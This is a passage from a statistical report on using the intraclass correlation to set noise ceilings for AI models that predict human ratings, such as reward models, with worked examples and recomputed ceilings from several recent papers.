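# Intraclass correlation as a noise ceiling for AI models of human judgement

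## Repeated ratings, reliability and the models scored against them

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely several ratings of the same thing resemble one another. Researchers use it to judge how far they can trust a set of human ratings and, more recently, to work out how well any model could predict those ratings. They call this upper limit the noise ceiling, and it exists because people disagree. When five people score the same chatbot answer for helpfulness, they rarely all give the same score, and part of each score depends on the rater rather than the answer. A model given only the answer cannot predict that part.

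A model whose scores correlate 0.60 with human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, may be poor or close to the best possible. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models*, describe the same ambiguity in models of nerve cells: a correlation of 0.5 may come from an excellent model of noisy data, a rather poor model of clean data, or something in between. To tell these cases apart, one has to know how noisy the data are, which for human ratings requires more than one rating of each item.

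### Models of human judgement

The answer matters a great deal when the model is a reward model, because developers use its scores to train another model. A reward model takes in a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number, which should be high when people would like the response. The second model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the second model towards responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

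There are two common ways to train a reward model. In one, people rate each response by itself, say from 1 to 5, and training adjusts the reward model until its output lies close to their ratings. In the other, people look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on the subject, reports that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps the ratings on the side. To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

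$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices people made. This produces a numerical scale even though no rater gave a number.

Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that one number compresses, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. The interface limits the answers a rater can give. Some comparison sites offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while the interface used for Anthropic's early Claude models had eight points and no tie, so a rater with no preference had to favour one response anyway.

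Other systems undergo the same kind of test. Speech-quality predictors estimate the average mark, usually out of five, that a panel of listeners would give a recording, so engineers don't have to assemble a panel every time they change a codec or a synthetic voice. Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges of other models' answers, and check their grades against human ones.

Models of perception are a further case, and one of them shows how little a raw correlation conveys. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, took 72 networks that engineers had trained to recognise objects and that had never learned anything about feelings. They fitted a simple linear readout to each network and compared its predictions with people's average ratings of how beautiful the images were. The mean correlation was 0.746 on one set of 900 images and 0.671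 on another set of 562. The first result looks better, but people also agreed with each other much more about the first set. There, an average participant's ratings correlated 0.752 with the mean of everyone else's; in the second set the figure was only 0.461. Against a typical person, then, the networks roughly drew level in the first set and did far better in the second, where their raw score was lower. (A typical person's score is not the noise ceiling, which lies higher.)

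### Splitting a rating into signal and noise

An item is anything people rate, such as an AI response, an image or a speech clip. A rater is a person who gives a rating or makes a choice. When each item has several ratings, the usual target for a model is the mean rating, the plain average of an item's ratings.

From here on, this report relies mainly on two statistics, variance and the Pearson correlation. Variance measures spread and is the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the covariance of the two lists (the average product of their distances from their own means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. The correlation doesn't depend on the level or scale of either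 list, so a model's correlation with the ratings doesn't fall if its scores are all two points too high or spread twice as widely.

An item's signal is the average rating it would get from infinitely many raters from the same population. Any real person's rating will differ from the signal, and that difference is rating noise. The signal need not be the truth about the item. If the whole population overrates confident answers, the overrating is part of the signal.

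An invented dataset makes the split easier to see. A company has a large number of AI responses and wants to know how helpful each one is. For every response it draws five raters at random from a large pool, and they rate helpfulness on a sliding scale on which the average rating is 5. Three things make the ratings vary:

- Responses differ in how helpful people in general find them. The variance of the signal across responses, or item variance, is 1.0.
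- Raters differ in how strict they are, and a strict rater marks every response down. This rater severity has a variance of 0.5.
- Whatever remains is the residual, with a variance of 1.5. It includes a rater's particular taste for this particular response, as well as haste, mood and slips of the hand.

The table gives all five ratings for two of the responses. Each rating is the sum of the three columns before it. In the severity column, negative values indicate a strict rater and positive values indicate a lenient one.

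| Response | Rater | Signal | Severity | Residual | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6.0 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 5.5 |
| A | 2 | 6.0 | +0.6 | +1.3 | 7.9 |
| A | 3 | 6.0 | +0.1 | −1.7 | 4.4 |
| A | 4 | 6.0 | −0.4 | +0.9 | 6.5 |
| A | 5 | 6.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 6.2 |
| B | 1 | 4.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 2 | 4.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | 5.0 |
| B | 6 | 4.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | 7.0 |
| B | 7 | 4.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 3.1 |
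| B | 8 | 4.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 | 5.6 |

A real dataset would contain only the last column. Response A is more helpful than B by 1.8 points, yet rater 6 gives B a 7.0, which is higher than four of the five ratings of A. Some of that is leniency, but most of it is residual. Rater 1's severity lowers both ratings by 0.9 points. Rater 3 is hardly lenient or strict but disliked A, perhaps because A was long and rater 3 prefers short answers, or perhaps because rater 3 was tired. Nobody can tell which from one rating per person per response.

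The means are more accurate than the single ratings. A averages 6.1 and B averages 4.7, so the order is correct and the gap is 1.4 instead of 1.8. High and low ratings partly cancel, but three of B's five raters happened to be lenient, so B's mean is half a point above the signal.

### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

Reliability is the share of the variance in the observed scores that is variance of the signal. At 1, every difference between scores reflects a real difference between items, and at 0 the scores are all noise. The ICC is a family of estimates of this share, computed from data with several ratings per item. For a single rating the formula, in the version that Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* presents, has the same three components as the helpfulness data:

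$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{rater variance} + \text{residual variance}} = \frac{1.0}{1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5} \approx 0.33$$

So a third of the variance among single helpfulness ratings comes from the responses and two thirds from the raters and their moods. If we pick two raters at random for each response and correlate the first raters' ratings with the second raters', the expected correlation is also 0.33.

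Averaging ratings raises the reliability. The noise in one rating has a variance of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. In the mean of five independent ratings, the noise variance falls to 2.0/5 = 0.4, while the item variance stays at 1.0. The reliability of the mean is therefore 1.0/1.4, or about 0.71. It makes little sense to call a dataset reliable without specifying whether that refers to a single rating or the mean of several. The highest correlation a model can attain is the square root of the reliability of the score it has to predict.

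Unofficial Google Data Science decline to give a general threshold for the ICC. They mention a well-known convention that treats anything above 0.6 as acceptable, but they often accept much less on subjective tasks. Their one firm test is to compute the raters' share of the variance in the same way and reject the data if it exceeds the items' share. The helpfulness data pass, because rater severity accounts for 0.17 of the variance and the responses account for 0.33.

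Highly reliable ratings can still be wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read five pounds too heavy every morning. The same article describes a less obvious case. Google had several hundred advertisements checked for policy violations by a group of experts and two groups of generalists, one using old labelling tools and the other using new ones. The generalists with the old tools agreed with one another even more than the experts did, but they appeared to flag too many advertisements. Reliability alone would have favoured the old tools, because the generalists with the new ones agreed less among themselves, but the new-tool group's pooled judgements came much closer to those of the experts.

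### From Spearman to the noise ceiling

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reviewed earlier studies that had failed to connect simple mental tests with ratings of intelligence. According to Revelle's *Charles Spearman* (2014), he concluded that the low correlations reflected poor measurement more than a weak underlying relationship. Noise in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero, which can make a good predictor look bad. This effect is called attenuation. Spearman treated an observed score as a true score plus an error, used parallel tests to estimate the size of the error, and corrected the correlation accordingly. His true score corresponds to what this report calls the signal.

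Rating more items does not reduce attenuation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between the observed and the true correlation. A company that rates ten thousand responses instead of one thousand will know its model's correlation more precisely, but the correlation will be just as attenuated. Collecting more ratings of each response does help, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. Spearman and William Brown published it separately in the same 1910 volume of the *British Journal of Psychology*, after Brown had devoted much of his doctoral thesis to criticising Spearman. For the helpfulness ratings, the formula gives an increase in reliability from 0.33 to 0.71.

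The ICC instead comes from the study of family resemblance. Correlating twins' heights with Pearson's formula requires putting one twin in the first column and the other in the second, but the choice is arbitrary. Ronald Fisher's version uses one mean and one standard deviation, calculated from both columns together. Fisher later placed it within the analysis of variance, his method for dividing total variance among its sources. Ratings of one response, like twins, belong together but come in no particular order. In 1979, Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss worked out how to apply the ICC to raters and distinguished several forms of it according to how a study assigns raters to items.

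Spearman's problem came up again when neuroscientists began to build models of the brain. A neuron responds somewhat differently each time an animal hears the same sound, so repeating the sound serves the same purpose as having several people rate a chatbot's answer. Schoppe and colleagues describe two early remedies. Maneesh Sahani and Jennifer Linden separated the part of the response that depends on the stimulus from the part that does not, and judged a model only on the first part. Anne Hsu and colleagues divided a model's correlation by the highest correlation possible given the noise.

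Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, define the noise ceiling as the correlation expected, given the noise, from the true model that generated the data. They recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If the best model reaches a ceiling that is far below 1, they recommend improving the measurements, because the current ones can't show what is still wrong with the model. Psychologists have since brought the idea back to human judgement. For instance, *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (2023) adapts it to models that predict which emotion people will see in a face.

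Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) explicitly link noise ceilings to the ICC in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, their study of ceilings for brain-scan data. They also point out that the usual definition of the ceiling counts only the noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. A reward model can therefore miss its ceiling because it had too few training examples, even if its design could reach it.

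## Why reliability limits correlation, and why the limit is a square root

Two random raters' helpfulness ratings correlate at about 0.33, but a perfect model's scores would correlate with either rater's at 0.58, because the model's scores need not contain any noise. The noise in one rater's ratings multiplies the correlation by some factor below 1, and comparing two equally noisy raters applies that factor twice. The limit for a model is therefore the square root of the correlation between raters.

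### The best possible predictor

Let X be an item drawn at random from a population, and let Y be the score people gave it, either a single rating or the mean of several. A model f turns the item into a number, f(X). The noise ceiling is the highest correlation between f(X) and Y that any function f could achieve, whether or not anyone could train it. The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* gives a three-step proof that the best f is a copy of the signal.

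Write the signal as s(X) = E[Y|X], the expected score of item X, and the noise as N = Y − s(X), which averages zero for every item. The covariance between the model and the scores then splits in two:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),Y)=\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),s(X))+\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),N)=\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),s(X))$$

The term with N vanishes because f(X) is fixed for any given item and the noise around that item averages zero. This assumes that the model's only input is the item. If the input also identified the rater as rater 1, who is strict, the model could predict part of the noise, and the ceiling would not apply to it.

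The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the covariance of two quantities can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, and it equals that product only if one quantity is a rising straight-line function of the other. So Cov(f(X), s(X)) is at most SD(f(X)) × SD(s(X)). Dividing by SD(f(X)) × SD(Y) turns the covariance into a correlation, and the model's own standard deviation cancels:

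$$\operatorname{Corr}(f(X),Y)\le\frac{\operatorname{SD}(s(X))}{\operatorname{SD}(Y)}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y|X])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}}$$

A model that outputs the signal, on whatever scale, reaches this limit.

Finally, the law of total variance splits the variance of the scores into the variance of the signal and the average variance of the noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}(E[Y|X])+E[\operatorname{Var}(Y|X)]$$

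The fraction under the root is therefore the signal's share of the total variance, which is the reliability. A single helpfulness rating has a reliability of 0.333, so its ceiling is √0.333 = 0.577.

The proof needs few assumptions. The noise doesn't have to follow a bell curve, and it can be larger for some items than for others, since only its average variance enters the formula. But the ceiling does depend on the population of items, so a ceiling from one set of prompts can't simply be applied to another. If the company added many very good and very bad responses, so that the item variance rose from 1.0 to 2.0, the reliability of a single rating would rise to 0.5 and the ceiling to 0.71, although the raters were no more careful than before.

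The same algebra describes models that fall short of the signal. For any f,

$$\operatorname{Corr}(f(X),Y)=\operatorname{Corr}(f(X),s(X))\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

This is Spearman's attenuation with noise in only one of the two lists. If both lists are noisy, the correlation between them is multiplied by the square root of each list's reliability. Two random raters have the same signal and the same reliability, so their expected correlation is √0.333 × √0.333 = 0.333. A perfect model has no noise, so its expected correlation with one rater is √0.333 ≈ 0.577.

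Lage-Castellanos and colleagues derived the same ratio for brain scans. Some researchers had previously found the ceiling by simulation. They generated a noise-free response, added noise, correlated the two, and repeated this a thousand times. The formula gave identical answers in about 0.00007 seconds per voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) instead of 0.06. For the 50,000 voxels examined in each participant, the formula takes about four seconds and the simulation takes fifty minutes.

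They also showed that even a correct model can stay below the ceiling. They simulated brain responses from 128 features of the stimuli, then fitted a model with exactly those features, using a common method that shrinks the weights to avoid overfitting. Even with 1,260 training stimuli, the model did not reach the ceiling.

### Explained variance has a different limit

Many papers report explained variance instead of correlation. For predictions on new data, the usual definition is

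$$R^2=1-\frac{E[(Y-f(X))^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The signal is again the best predictor, because no other function of the item has a smaller average squared error. Its remaining error is the noise, so for single helpfulness ratings its R² is 1 − 2.0/3.0 = 0.333, which equals the ICC. The ICC is therefore the upper limit on explained variance, while its square root, 0.577, is the upper limit on correlation. A model that predicted the signal perfectly would reach both limits.

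An imperfect model can score very differently on correlation and R². R² penalises predictions on the wrong scale, as Lage-Castellanos and colleagues point out, while correlation ignores scale. A reward model that tracked helpfulness perfectly but produced numbers in the hundreds would reach the correlation ceiling and still have a very negative R².

The limit on correlation is the square root of the ICC, though the ICC itself is easily mistaken for it. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues write in their introduction that the bound on a model's performance corresponds to the ICC, which is right for explained variance, but their own formula for correlation has the square root. Suppose the company computes a reliability of 0.714 for its five-rating means and treats this as the highest possible correlation. A reward model that scores 0.75 would then seem to exceed the limit. The correct ceiling is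 √0.714 = 0.845, and the model has reached 89% of it.

Treating the reliability itself as the limit, instead of its square root, always makes the model look better than it is. The gap between the two numbers is widest at a reliability of 0.25, where the true limit is 0.50. The mistake matters much less for very reliable data, since the limit is 0.975 at a reliability of 0.95.

### How the ceiling rises with the number of ratings

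The formula for the ceiling holds for any score, so finding the ceiling for a mean of k ratings only requires the reliability of that mean. Calculating that reliability requires two further assumptions. The first is that all k raters of an item come from the same population, so each rating has the same expected value, s(X). The second is that their noise is independent, so one rater's error does not help predict another's.

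Call the variance of the signal S and the noise variance of one rating V. Averaging k independent ratings leaves S alone and divides V by k. Multiplying the top and bottom of the resulting fraction by k gives

$$\rho_k=\frac{S}{S+V/k}=\frac{kS}{kS+V}$$

Now divide the top and bottom by S + V. Since the reliability of one rating is ρ₁ = S/(S + V), the top becomes kρ₁ and the bottom becomes kρ₁ + (1 − ρ₁). The result is the Spearman–Brown formula, and its square root is the ceiling:

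$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1},\qquad \text{ceiling}_k=\sqrt{\frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}}$$

For the helpfulness data, ρ₁ is one third and the reliability simplifies to k/(k + 2). Rater severity counts as noise here because each response has its own five raters. If the same five people had rated everything, their severity would have shifted every mean by the same amount and left the correlation unchanged, which is one reason the ICC has several forms. The last column of the table is for one model whose scores correlate 0.70 with the signal.

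| Ratings per response | Noise variance of the mean | Reliability | Noise ceiling | Observed correlation of the imperfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.333 | 0.577 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.714 | 0.845 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.833 | 0.913 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.69 |

The model is the same in every row, but its score rises from 0.40 to 0.69 as the company pays for more ratings. Someone comparing two reward models, one tested on single ratings and the other on means of five ratings, could easily pick the worse one.

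The first few extra ratings help most. Going from one rating to five raises the ceiling by 0.27, while going from 20 to 100 raises it by less than 0.04 and costs 80 more ratings per response. To find the number of ratings needed for a particular ceiling c, rearrange the formula:

$$k=\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}\times\frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_1}$$

A ceiling of 0.95 takes 19 ratings per response in the helpfulness data.

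### How safe does this street look?

Real single ratings can be much less reliable than the invented ones. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds walking routes through streets that look safe. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, captions each street photograph, and a classifier sorts the captions into low, neutral and high risk. To test the system, the researchers asked people to imagine standing in a street in Huddersfield, England, and rate how safe they felt from 1 to 5. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs in 70 sessions.

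People disagreed a great deal. Two raters of the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, and almost three quarters of pairs differed by at least one point. Parkinson and colleagues put the reliability of a single rating at 0.138 and the noise ceiling at 0.737. The classifier's predictions correlated only 0.262 with the mean ratings.

The published ceiling of 0.737 doesn't quite match the reported reliability of 0.525, whose square root is 0.725. A ceiling of 0.737 would require a reliability of 0.543. The researchers randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, averaged each half's ratings and correlated the two sets of means. The mean correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.356, which the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 converts to a full-panel reliability of 2 × 0.356/1.356 = 0.525. Averaging over splits can't explain the difference, because taking the square root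 of each split's reliability before averaging would give slightly less than 0.725.

The single-rating reliability has a similar problem. Working back from 0.525 with an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph gives 0.130, but the published figure is 0.138, which fits the ceiling of 0.737. The published values for other numbers of ratings imply about 0.134.

A larger discrepancy comes from using the average number of ratings per photograph, which Parkinson and colleagues warn about. Every participant saw the same 16 photographs, so these received about 64 ratings each, while the other 478 received only five or six. The noise variance in a mean of k ratings is proportional to 1/k, so the right quantity to average across photographs is 1/k. That average corresponds to about 5.7 ratings per photograph instead of 7.4, which puts the reliability of a single rating at roughly 0.16.

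| Ratings per photograph | Published ceiling | Recomputed from 0.138 | Recomputed from the half-panels, with 5.7 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.371 | about 0.40 |
| As collected | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.785 | about 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.873 | about 0.89 |

The classifier reaches 36% of the corrected ceiling, close to the paper's 35%, and the ceiling still rises steeply with more ratings in every column. Parkinson and colleagues recommend collecting 20 to 30 ratings per photograph for a smaller set of photographs. A ceiling of 0.95 would take roughly 50 to 60 ratings per photograph, about three times as many as in the helpfulness data.

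The ceiling also helps to interpret their most surprising result. They built a second version of the system that did 44% better on a benchmark of 49 photographs from elsewhere, yet its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.250, no better than the first version's. They suggest that something external limited both versions. Rating noise can't be that limit, since both versions are far below the ceiling. Attenuation shrinks both scores by the same factor, so if the second version's correlation with the signal had been 44% higher, it would have scored about 0.38. Their other explanation, that the 49 photographs were too few and too unlike British streets, seems much more likely.

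### Two half-panels agree less than the best model could

The correlation between two half-panels is a popular measure of reliability because it is easy to compute, but it is not the ceiling for a model that has to predict the full panel's mean. Two corrections lie between them. The correlation is the reliability of a panel half the size, so it first has to go through the Spearman–Brown formula, and then comes the square root. If r is the correlation between the halves,

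$$\text{ceiling}=\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

Suppose each response has ten helpfulness ratings, and the means of two halves of five correlate at 0.714. The Spearman-Brown correction raises this to 0.833, the reliability of the ten-rating mean. The square root of 0.833 is 0.913, which is the ceiling on a model's correlation with that mean. Leaving out either correction makes the ceiling too low, so the model looks closer to it than it is.

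Recent papers differ in which split-half figures they report. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports both the raw correlation between halves and the Spearman–Brown value. *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision-Language Representations of Built Environments* (2026) estimates reliability as the mean raw correlation over 1,000 splits, which understates the reliability of the full panel. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) draws reference lines at the mean correlation over 10,000 splits. This is a fair way to mark human consistency, but treating the lines as the highest score a model could get would set the limit too low.

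Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) use the half-panel correlation as a limit in *Visual Affect Analysis*, where they asked vision-language models to predict the emotions people feel when they look at pictures. One of their datasets contains 480 AI-generated images, each rated by 50 to 70 people on scales from 1 to 7. The best model on average, Google DeepMind's Gemini-3-Flash, did well on most scales, but its predictions correlated only 0.39 with people's ratings of arousal, meaning how stirred up or alert an image makes them feel. The researchers set the human ceiling for arousal at 0.69 and conclude that the model reached 56% of it.

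Whether 0.69 already includes a correction for panel size makes a big difference. The figure comes from *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* (Behnke and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the images. Nowicki and colleagues repeated the calculation and matched all the official values to within 0.006. They describe splitting the raters into halves, correlating each half's mean ratings across images and using the resulting coefficient as the bound, but they don't mention a correction.

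Their treatment of an older picture set, the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), supports the same conclusion. They had no individual ratings for it, so they estimated reliability from the published means and standard deviations. That method gives the reliability of the full panel of 60, which they then converted to the "split-half scale" to make it comparable with the other figures. The conversion would have been unnecessary if those figures had already described full panels, so 0.69 is almost certainly a raw correlation between half-panels.

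The corrected reliability is then 2 × 0.69/1.69 = 0.817, and the ceiling is its square root, 0.904. Gemini-3-Flash's share falls from 56% to 43%. Even if 0.69 were already the corrected reliability, the ceiling would still be its square root, 0.83, and the share would be 47%. The table applies the full correction to several scales.

| Scale | Half-panel correlation | Corrected ceiling | Gemini-3-Flash | Published share | Corrected share |
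|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust, AI-generated images | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 98% | 96% |
| Excitement, AI-generated images | 0.94 | 0.984 | 0.63 | 67% | 64% |
| Awe, AI-generated images | 0.89 | 0.970 | 0.75 | 85% | 77% |
| Arousal, AI-generated images | 0.69 | 0.904 | 0.39 | 56% | 43% |
| Surprise, IAPS | 0.92 | 0.979 | 0.59 | 65% | 60% |
| Arousal, IAPS | 0.85 | 0.959 | 0.58 | 68% | 61% |

The correction hardly matters for disgust, on which people agree almost completely, and matters most for arousal. It strengthens the paper's main conclusion about arousal, that noisy ratings alone do not explain the models' poor performance. The best model for arousal, the small open model Intern-VL-3.5-8B, correlated 0.56 with the ratings of the AI-generated images. That is 81% of the uncorrected limit of 0.69, but only 62% of the corrected limit of 0.904.

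The corrected ceiling is still an estimate. The tutorial on noise ceilings warns that the half-panel method is biased in small samples and can give poor estimates when the halves barely correlate. The tutorial author's laboratory used it with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions of each. In simulations with a known ceiling, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues found that splitting the data was accurate on average, but its estimates varied more than those from methods that estimate the noise variance directly. In scans of ten people listening to 168 sounds, splitting gave slightly higher ceilings than direct estimation for every participant, and Lage-Castellanos and colleagues suggest using the more conservative figure.

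When the ceiling is uncertain, a good model can score above it by chance. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues therefore advise publishing the raw correlation next to the ceiling. A correlation of 0.1 under a ceiling of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8 are both 50% of the ceiling, but the first may be hard to distinguish from no correlation. The raw figures also let others check the arithmetic, and the papers on street safety and on emotion both publish them.

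## Choosing and estimating the right intraclass correlation

A noise ceiling is calculated from a reliability, which can be estimated in several ways. The six common versions of the ICC range from 0.17 to 0.91 on a set of 24 ratings that Shrout and Fleiss published in 1979. They differ in what they count as noise and in whether they measure the reliability of a single rating or of the mean of several. The right version depends on who rated what and which scores the model has to predict.

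### One table, six intraclass correlations

AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlation* reprints the ratings, in which each of six items has four scores.

| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 7.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.75 |
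| Mean | 7.67 | 2.50 | 4.33 | 6.67 | 5.29 |

An analysis of variance works with sums of squared distances. For the items, we square the distance between each item's mean and the overall mean of 5.29, add up the six squares, and multiply by four because each mean averages four ratings. The result is 56.21.

The next step is to square each rating's distance from its own item's mean and add up the squares. Item 1 has a mean of 6, so its ratings contribute 3² + 4² + 1² + 2² = 30, and all six items together contribute 112.75. Much of this comes from differences in the raters' severity, since rater 1 averages 7.67 and rater 2 only 2.50. Differences between the raters' means account for 97.46 of the 112.75, which leaves a residual of 15.29. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of distances in it that are free to vary) gives a mean square.

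| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between items | 56.21 | 5 | B = 11.24 |
| Within items | 112.75 | 18 | W = 6.26 |
| – raters | 97.46 | 3 | R = 32.49 |
| – residual | 15.29 | 15 | E = 1.02 |

B includes noise as well as item variance, because noise also spreads the item means. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives the relation for the simplest case, in which all variation within an item is noise. With k ratings per item, B is on average the noise variance plus k times the item variance, and W is on average the noise variance. The item variance is therefore about (11.24 − 6.26)/4 = 1.24, and the one-way ICC of a single rating is 1.24/(1.24 + 6.26) = 0.17.

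If the same four people rated all six items, a two-way analysis can separate differences in rater severity from the other sources of variance. The item variance is (11.24 − 1.02)/4 = 2.56, the rater variance is (32.49 − 1.02)/6 = 5.24 and the residual variance is 1.02. An absolute-agreement ICC counts the rater variance as noise, while a consistency ICC leaves it out. The formulas below compute the ICC directly from the mean squares, where n is the number of items.

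| Form | Single rating | Mean of k ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | (B − W) / B |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n) | (B − E) / (B + (R − E)/n) |
| Two-way, consistency | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E) | (B − E) / B |

For the 24 ratings they give:

| Form | Single rating | Mean of four | Noise ceiling for the mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
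| One-way | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Two-way, consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In Shrout and Fleiss's numbering, ICC(1,k) is the one-way form for a mean, ICC(2,k) measures absolute agreement and ICC(3,k) measures consistency. Other papers call the last two ICC(A,k) and ICC(C,k), which is clearer because the numbers also indicate whether the raters are random or fixed. A two-way random model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, while a two-way mixed model treats them as the only raters of interest. Shrout and Fleiss offered agreement only with random raters and consistency only with fixed ones. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark complain that methodologists still confuse the choice between random and fixed raters with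 the choice between agreement and consistency. Liljequist and colleagues use the same consistency formula for single ratings in both models.

Ten Hove and colleagues think researchers should almost never treat raters as fixed. The raters in a study are seldom everyone who could have done the job, and if they were, researchers would have no other raters to generalise to. Ten Hove and colleagues would treat even the justices of the US Supreme Court as random raters, since the court's membership changes and other candidates exist. A noise ceiling also calls for random raters, because its signal is an average over a whole population of raters.

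### Matching the form to the rating design

The 24 numbers alone don't show which form is right because, as AgreeStat points out, several designs could have produced them. If each item had its own four raters, "rater 1" is a different person in every row, so the column means are meaningless and only the one-way form makes sense. If the same four people rated every item, all three formulas can be computed, but a ceiling on correlation needs the consistency form. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend consistency whenever an analysis depends on how items compare with each other, as correlations and regressions do. They reserve absolute agreement for scores that must meet a fixed threshold, such as exam marks.

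The ceiling of 0.845 for the helpfulness data comes from a one-way ICC, since each response has its own five raters. If the same five people rated every response, differences in their severity would no longer count as error, and only the residual would. The reliability would be 1.0/(1.0 + 1.5/5) = 0.769 and the ceiling 0.877. This treats the whole residual as unpredictable, although the part due to raters' lasting personal tastes may be predictable. An absolute-agreement ICC would still give a reliability of 0.714 and a ceiling of 0.845, which would be too low.

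The one-way formula does even worse on these data because it subtracts rater variance that the differences between item means don't contain. The expected mean squares are B = 5 × 1.0 + 1.5 = 6.5 and W = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0, so the formula gives (6.5 − 2.0)/6.5 = 0.692 and a ceiling of 0.832.

Liljequist and colleagues suggest computing all three single-rating forms of the ICC to check whether raters differ in severity. If the three values nearly agree, the raters hardly differ. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, they do differ, and the one-way ICC is misleading. The values of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 are an extreme example of such a difference. The check requires each column of ratings to come from one person, so it can't be used when every item has different raters.

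Many projects fall between the two designs. A pool of people shares the work, and any two items have some raters in common but not all. Ten Hove and colleagues call this an incomplete design and count only part of the rater variance as noise:

$$\text{noise variance of the mean}=q\times\text{rater variance}+\frac{\text{residual variance}}{k}$$

To find q, take each pair of items and divide the number of raters they share by the product of their numbers of ratings. Average this over all pairs and subtract the result from 1/k. If items have different numbers of ratings, k is the harmonic mean, which amounts to averaging 1/k as in the street-safety data. When each item draws its raters at random from a pool of N people, the average overlap works out at 1/N, so q is 1/k − 1/N. For the helpfulness data, with five ratings per response:

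| Raters in the pool | q | Reliability of the mean | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.877 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.741 | 0.861 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.727 | 0.853 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.719 | 0.848 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.714 | 0.845 |

A company with 50 raters can use the one-way form with almost no effect on the ceiling. Even with ten raters, the ceiling changes by less than 0.02. The choice of form matters much more when raters differ a lot in severity, as in Shrout and Fleiss's ratings, where the candidate ceilings range from 0.67 to 0.95.

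### SCRIBE and uneven numbers of ratings

The ratings in *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) came from a large pool, but the number of ratings varied by item. The paper's system prompts four open language models to rate how strongly a property applies to a word, from 0 to 6, and averages their scores. Context can change the score, so a bus should score higher on motion in "The bus sped down the highway" than in "The bus was parked at the station".

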